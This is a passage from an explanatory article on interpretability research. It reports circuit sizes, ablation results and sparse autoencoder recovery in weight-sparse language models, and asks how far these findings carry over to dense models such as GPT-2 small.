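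Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that preserved about 95% of that probability when all other MLP neurons were set to zero. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The median circuit size across all successful prompts was 12 neurons.

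The boundaries look less secure when they ablate the circuits:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for a faithfulness of 0.95 | Probability left after ablating them, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 1% |
| oven | 14 | 6% |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| read | 10 | 60% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them has little effect on the prediction. In six of the 15 successful cases, more than 30% of the original probability remained after the circuit's neurons were removed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways, so even a network with very selective neurons can have several sufficient circuits for one answer. Each search also used a single prompt and left the attention heads intact, which limits what it can show about a circuit's boundary.

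The model is more useful for testing methods that learn new units. The true units in each MLP are its neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the output when active. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, each with the correct number of units and the correct number active at once. They compared each neuron's true vector with the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity, which would be 1 for perfect recovery, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, even though the autoencoder could have represented the true vectors exactly. Reconstructing activations well does not guarantee that a method has found the units the network uses.

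### What carries over to ordinary networks

A method that recovers the circuit in a compiled or specially trained network can find a clean boundary where one exists. This doesn't show that GPT-2 small has such a boundary, because the compiler or the training penalties created the boundaries in the built networks. Most of these networks also do only one task, so they can't be used to test whether a method separates mechanisms that share parts. Failure on a built network is more informative than success, unless it comes from some peculiarity of that network, such as unusually small gradients.

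Sparse language models are a partial exception because nobody chooses their circuits, although their training favours small ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can interpret many of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models. It also finds that the same weight can take part in several circuits, so circuit boundaries can overlap even in these models.

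Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Diluting the brackets with a long list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two kinds of model represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the dense model processes it with an equally small set of parts.

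Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs with 8,192. The imitation was close, but a typical dense neuron combined the work of about 150 sparse ones, and the work of each sparse neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones. A circuit of a few sparse neurons would therefore have no counterpart with an equally clean boundary among the dense neurons. Ordinary training may not mix neurons so thoroughly, since Arora and colleagues found a small circuit of neurons for verb agreement in a standard language model. But no circuit for verb agreement in that model is known independently, so theirs cannot be checked against one.
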